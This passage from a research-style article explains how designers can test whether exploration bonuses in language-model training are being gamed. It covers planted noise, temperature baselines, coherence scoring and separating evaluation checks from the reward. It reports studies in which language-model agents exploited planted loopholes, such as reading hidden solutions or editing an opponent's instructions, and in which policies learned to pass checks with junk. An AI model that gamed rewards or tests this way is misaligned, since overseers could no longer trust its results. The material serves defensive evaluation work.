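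Semantic entropy also doesn't show why answers vary. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that it is zero when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer, and *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) notes that it is high when a question has many correct answers.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one that lacked a necessary fact. They tested how well 16 uncertainty scores identified the answers to reject, averaging the results over five models, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a random one.

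| Uncertainty score | Single-answer questions | All three kinds together |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density, a related measure | 0.644 | 0.379 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.319 |

Every method performed worse when the other kinds of question were added. This suggests that filtering a question generator's output will be difficult, because the generator can write all three kinds and the solver may be uncertain about each.

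*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) recommends examining the possible interpretations of an ambiguous question instead of its answers. For the sweets question, a model could list "Anna is older" and "Ben is older", which would reveal the missing fact even if the solver always answered 12.

Uncertainty about the next token can rise while uncertainty about the answer falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, studied ProRL, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Its average token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while the entropy of its final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. A designer who looked only at token entropy would have wrongly concluded that the model was considering more answers.

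### Planted noise

The designer can also add a source that is certain to be worthless and check whether the agent gets a bonus for using it. In a game, this could be an action that shows a random picture. For a language model, it could be a tool that returns random digits. The designer then tracks the bonus over time for both the planted noise and something learnable. A sound bonus may reward both at first, but the bonus for noise should soon disappear. If it continues, or if the policy uses the noise source more and more, the bonus is open to gaming.

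Hou and colleagues ran this test on several bonuses. With images of handwritten digits, a bonus based on the distance between states stayed higher for the random images than for the predictable one. In Atari games, they attached the noise to two extra idle actions, so the agents kept all their useful moves. The agent whose bonus had produced the highest score in ordinary Space Invaders then scored zero.

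A bonus that passes a test with simple noise may still fail with richer noise, and noise that is always present tests something different from noise the agent can trigger. If the policy never finds the planted noise source, the test provides no evidence about whether the bonus can be gamed. The designer should therefore also calculate the bonus directly on noise samples, without waiting for the policy to produce them.

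Planting noise for a language model that trains on an exploration bonus is still an untested proposal. However, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes for language-model agents. The agents played text games and had access to a set of files, which might include a hidden solution or source code with a deliberate bug. A program recorded whether an agent used a loophole. Across 12 models and 21 games, agents did so in an average of 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

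How often a model used one loophole poorly predicted how often it used another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs where it could, but edited them in only 5.7%. In a series of ten games, models often played several before first using a loophole, so a short test can miss the behaviour. After the first use, they nearly always used it again.

The program also counted any reading of the hidden solution as a hack. That is reasonable for these games, but an agent with a novelty bonus might open the file only because it was unfamiliar. A test with a planted loophole should therefore count a hack only when the agent does something exploration alone would not explain, such as submitting the hidden answer.

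### Task reward and a temperature control

Designers should plot the bonus and the task reward separately, because total reward can rise while task reward falls. After training, they should score the policy on the task alone and compare its pass@k with that of a baseline trained without the bonus. They should sample the baseline at several temperatures, because a higher temperature also makes answers more varied and requires no training. If the bonus-trained policy's advantage disappears when both policies have the same number of attempts, the bonus may have taught the model only to be more random.

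A plot of entropy can't replace a plot of task reward, because higher entropy can accompany lower accuracy on one test and higher accuracy on another. Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training on mathematics. It was −0.89 on the programming test LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on a test of following instructions.

Varying the sampling temperature can be a hard control to beat. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave Qwen3-4B 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem at a temperature of 0.6, and it solved 60.0% of the problems. Across temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 attempts at each one above zero, it solved 73.3%, because it solved different hard problems at different temperatures. The extra attempts don't explain the gain, since the model solved no more problems with 13,312 attempts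 at a single temperature than with 1,024.

Methods other than raising the temperature can also solve more problems with many attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write about 96% of the tokens, while a version trained with reinforcement learning wrote the rest, at points where the two models preferred different tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, the combination had a pass@256 of 67.5%, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, with almost no loss of accuracy on single attempts. A good bonus should therefore be able to beat the control.

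The control can also match entropy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raised a trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. On one set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. *TGRL* (2026) makes a similar comparison during training. It samples answers to each question at a low and a high temperature, and uses the difference in their rewards to estimate how much exploration helps on that question.

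*Rebellious Student* (2026) compared GRPO with and without an entropy bonus on AIME 2024 and AIME 2026, for k up to 256. The two curves were almost the same, and at small k the bonus made the results slightly worse. By this check, the bonus added very little exploration.

Pass@k rewards lucky guesses. A policy that picked a random whole number from 0 to 999 would solve an AIME problem 23% of the time with 256 attempts and 64% of the time with 1,024. When Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe increased the number of attempts to 13,312, the model produced correct answers to problems it had not solved before. GPT-5 compared the reasoning with human solutions, and all of these answers turned out to be guesses. A policy that writes noise and then names a number could therefore look like a good explorer unless somebody checks the reasoning.

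An overall percentage can also hide which questions a policy can no longer solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues listed the individual questions that each model solved. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The same kind of comparison can show a real expansion. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on one group of tasks, a trained tool-using agent scored slightly below its base model with one attempt but four points above it with 64.

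### Coherence and reading

The last check is to calculate the average surprise per token of the highest-scoring outputs under a reference model kept frozen during training, then read some of those outputs along with a random selection of others. If surprise rises with the bonus and a reader finds no new ideas, the policy is probably producing junk.

Reading the outputs confirmed the entropy explosion that Jiang and colleagues reported, but scoring them with a frozen model would also have detected it easily. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 152,064 have an average surprise of at least 11.9 nats under any reference model.

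Milder cases are harder to judge because a weak model can assign low probability to good reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured how improbable reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, was under ProRL's starting model. This surprise was 0.53 nats per token on AIME 2024 problems that the starting model could solve and ProRL could not, and 2.17 on problems that neither could solve. A strict limit on surprise might therefore reject the reasoning that the weaker model needs to learn.

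An average can also hide a short burst of noise. Forty random tokens in a 4,000-token answer add only about 0.12 nats to the average surprise per token, but they stand out if the designer scores the answer in short sections. Very low surprise is also worth checking because it may come from repetition.

### Four outputs and six checks

The next table applies the checks to four outputs that might earn a bonus. The new solution is a correct proof by a method the model has not used before. The ill-posed question is the one about the sweets, and the copied problem is an old problem with the names changed. Nobody has run this comparison, so the entries are predictions based on how the checks work.

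| Check | New solution | Random tokens | Ill-posed question | Copied problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on similar outputs | Log loss falls on held-out problems | No improvement on new strings | No trusted answer to train on | Little improvement, because the model knows it |
| Split the uncertainty | Models disagree until they learn the method | Randomness within each model | Either kind, depending on the models' habits | Little of either kind |
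| Rerun and reword | The checker's verdict stays the same | The text changes every time | Answers split, or one habit hides the problem | The answer stays the same |
| Compare with planted noise | Bonus fades as the method becomes familiar | Bonus lasts, as it does for the noise | Bonus lasts while the solver guesses | Bonus is small, unless new names count as novelty |
| Task reward and temperature | Solves problems that the control misses | Task reward falls | Bonus rises without the task reward | Bonus rises without the task reward |
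| Coherence and reading | May look odd, but a reader can follow it | Obvious gibberish | Fluent, but a careful reader notices the missing age | Fluent and sensible |

Random tokens fail all six checks, so a designer who tries the checks only on gibberish will overestimate how well they work. The copied problem contains no noise, so it passes the checks for randomness. The quickest way to catch it is to replace all the names and compare it with earlier problems. The ill-posed question is the hardest to classify automatically because the uncertainty it produces can look like ignorance.

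The new solution can also fail a check. The frozen model may score it as odd, and a copy of the model may not improve after training on only a few examples of a difficult method. One bad result is therefore a reason to read the output before rejecting it.

### Keeping checks out of the reward

Adding a successful check to the reward will make the policy train against it. Suppose a tenth of a policy's outputs are junk, and a check catches 95% of the junk without rejecting anything good. Only one in 181 of the outputs that pass is junk, which is an excellent result for an evaluation.

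Now suppose that the designer gives no reward to outputs that fail the check, and that junk that passes gets 0.5 more reward than a good output. Under the ideal update with a KL penalty of weight 1, each update multiplies the ratio of this junk to good outputs by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. After 11 updates, more junk than good output passes the same check, because training has selected for the junk that the check misses.

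It is still sensible to use some checks in the reward and keep others for evaluation only. R-Quest rewarded its generator partly on whether the solver judged a question valid, and self-play lasted much longer as a result. A policy can't learn to avoid invalid questions if nothing in its training penalises them. Repeated test runs and a validity judge are good candidates for training. Planted noise, the temperature control and human reading are more useful for evaluation, because they can reveal what the training checks have missed.

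If both stages need the same kind of check, they should use different versions of it. A KL penalty already trains the policy to stay close to a reference model, so the coherence check should use another model. Gibberish classifiers should also differ between stages, since an attacker trained against one may have learned its particular mistakes. Roth and colleagues warn that general-purpose language models can be unreliable and expensive judges, so replacing the judge with one would not fully solve the problem.

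Designers can end up optimising a check even if it never enters the reward. For example, a designer who trains fifty policies and keeps the one with the best coherence score is selecting for that score. The effect is much weaker than in training, because the designer can only choose among finished policies, but it grows with every run. It is therefore worth keeping one set of questions and one source of noise unused until the final choice.
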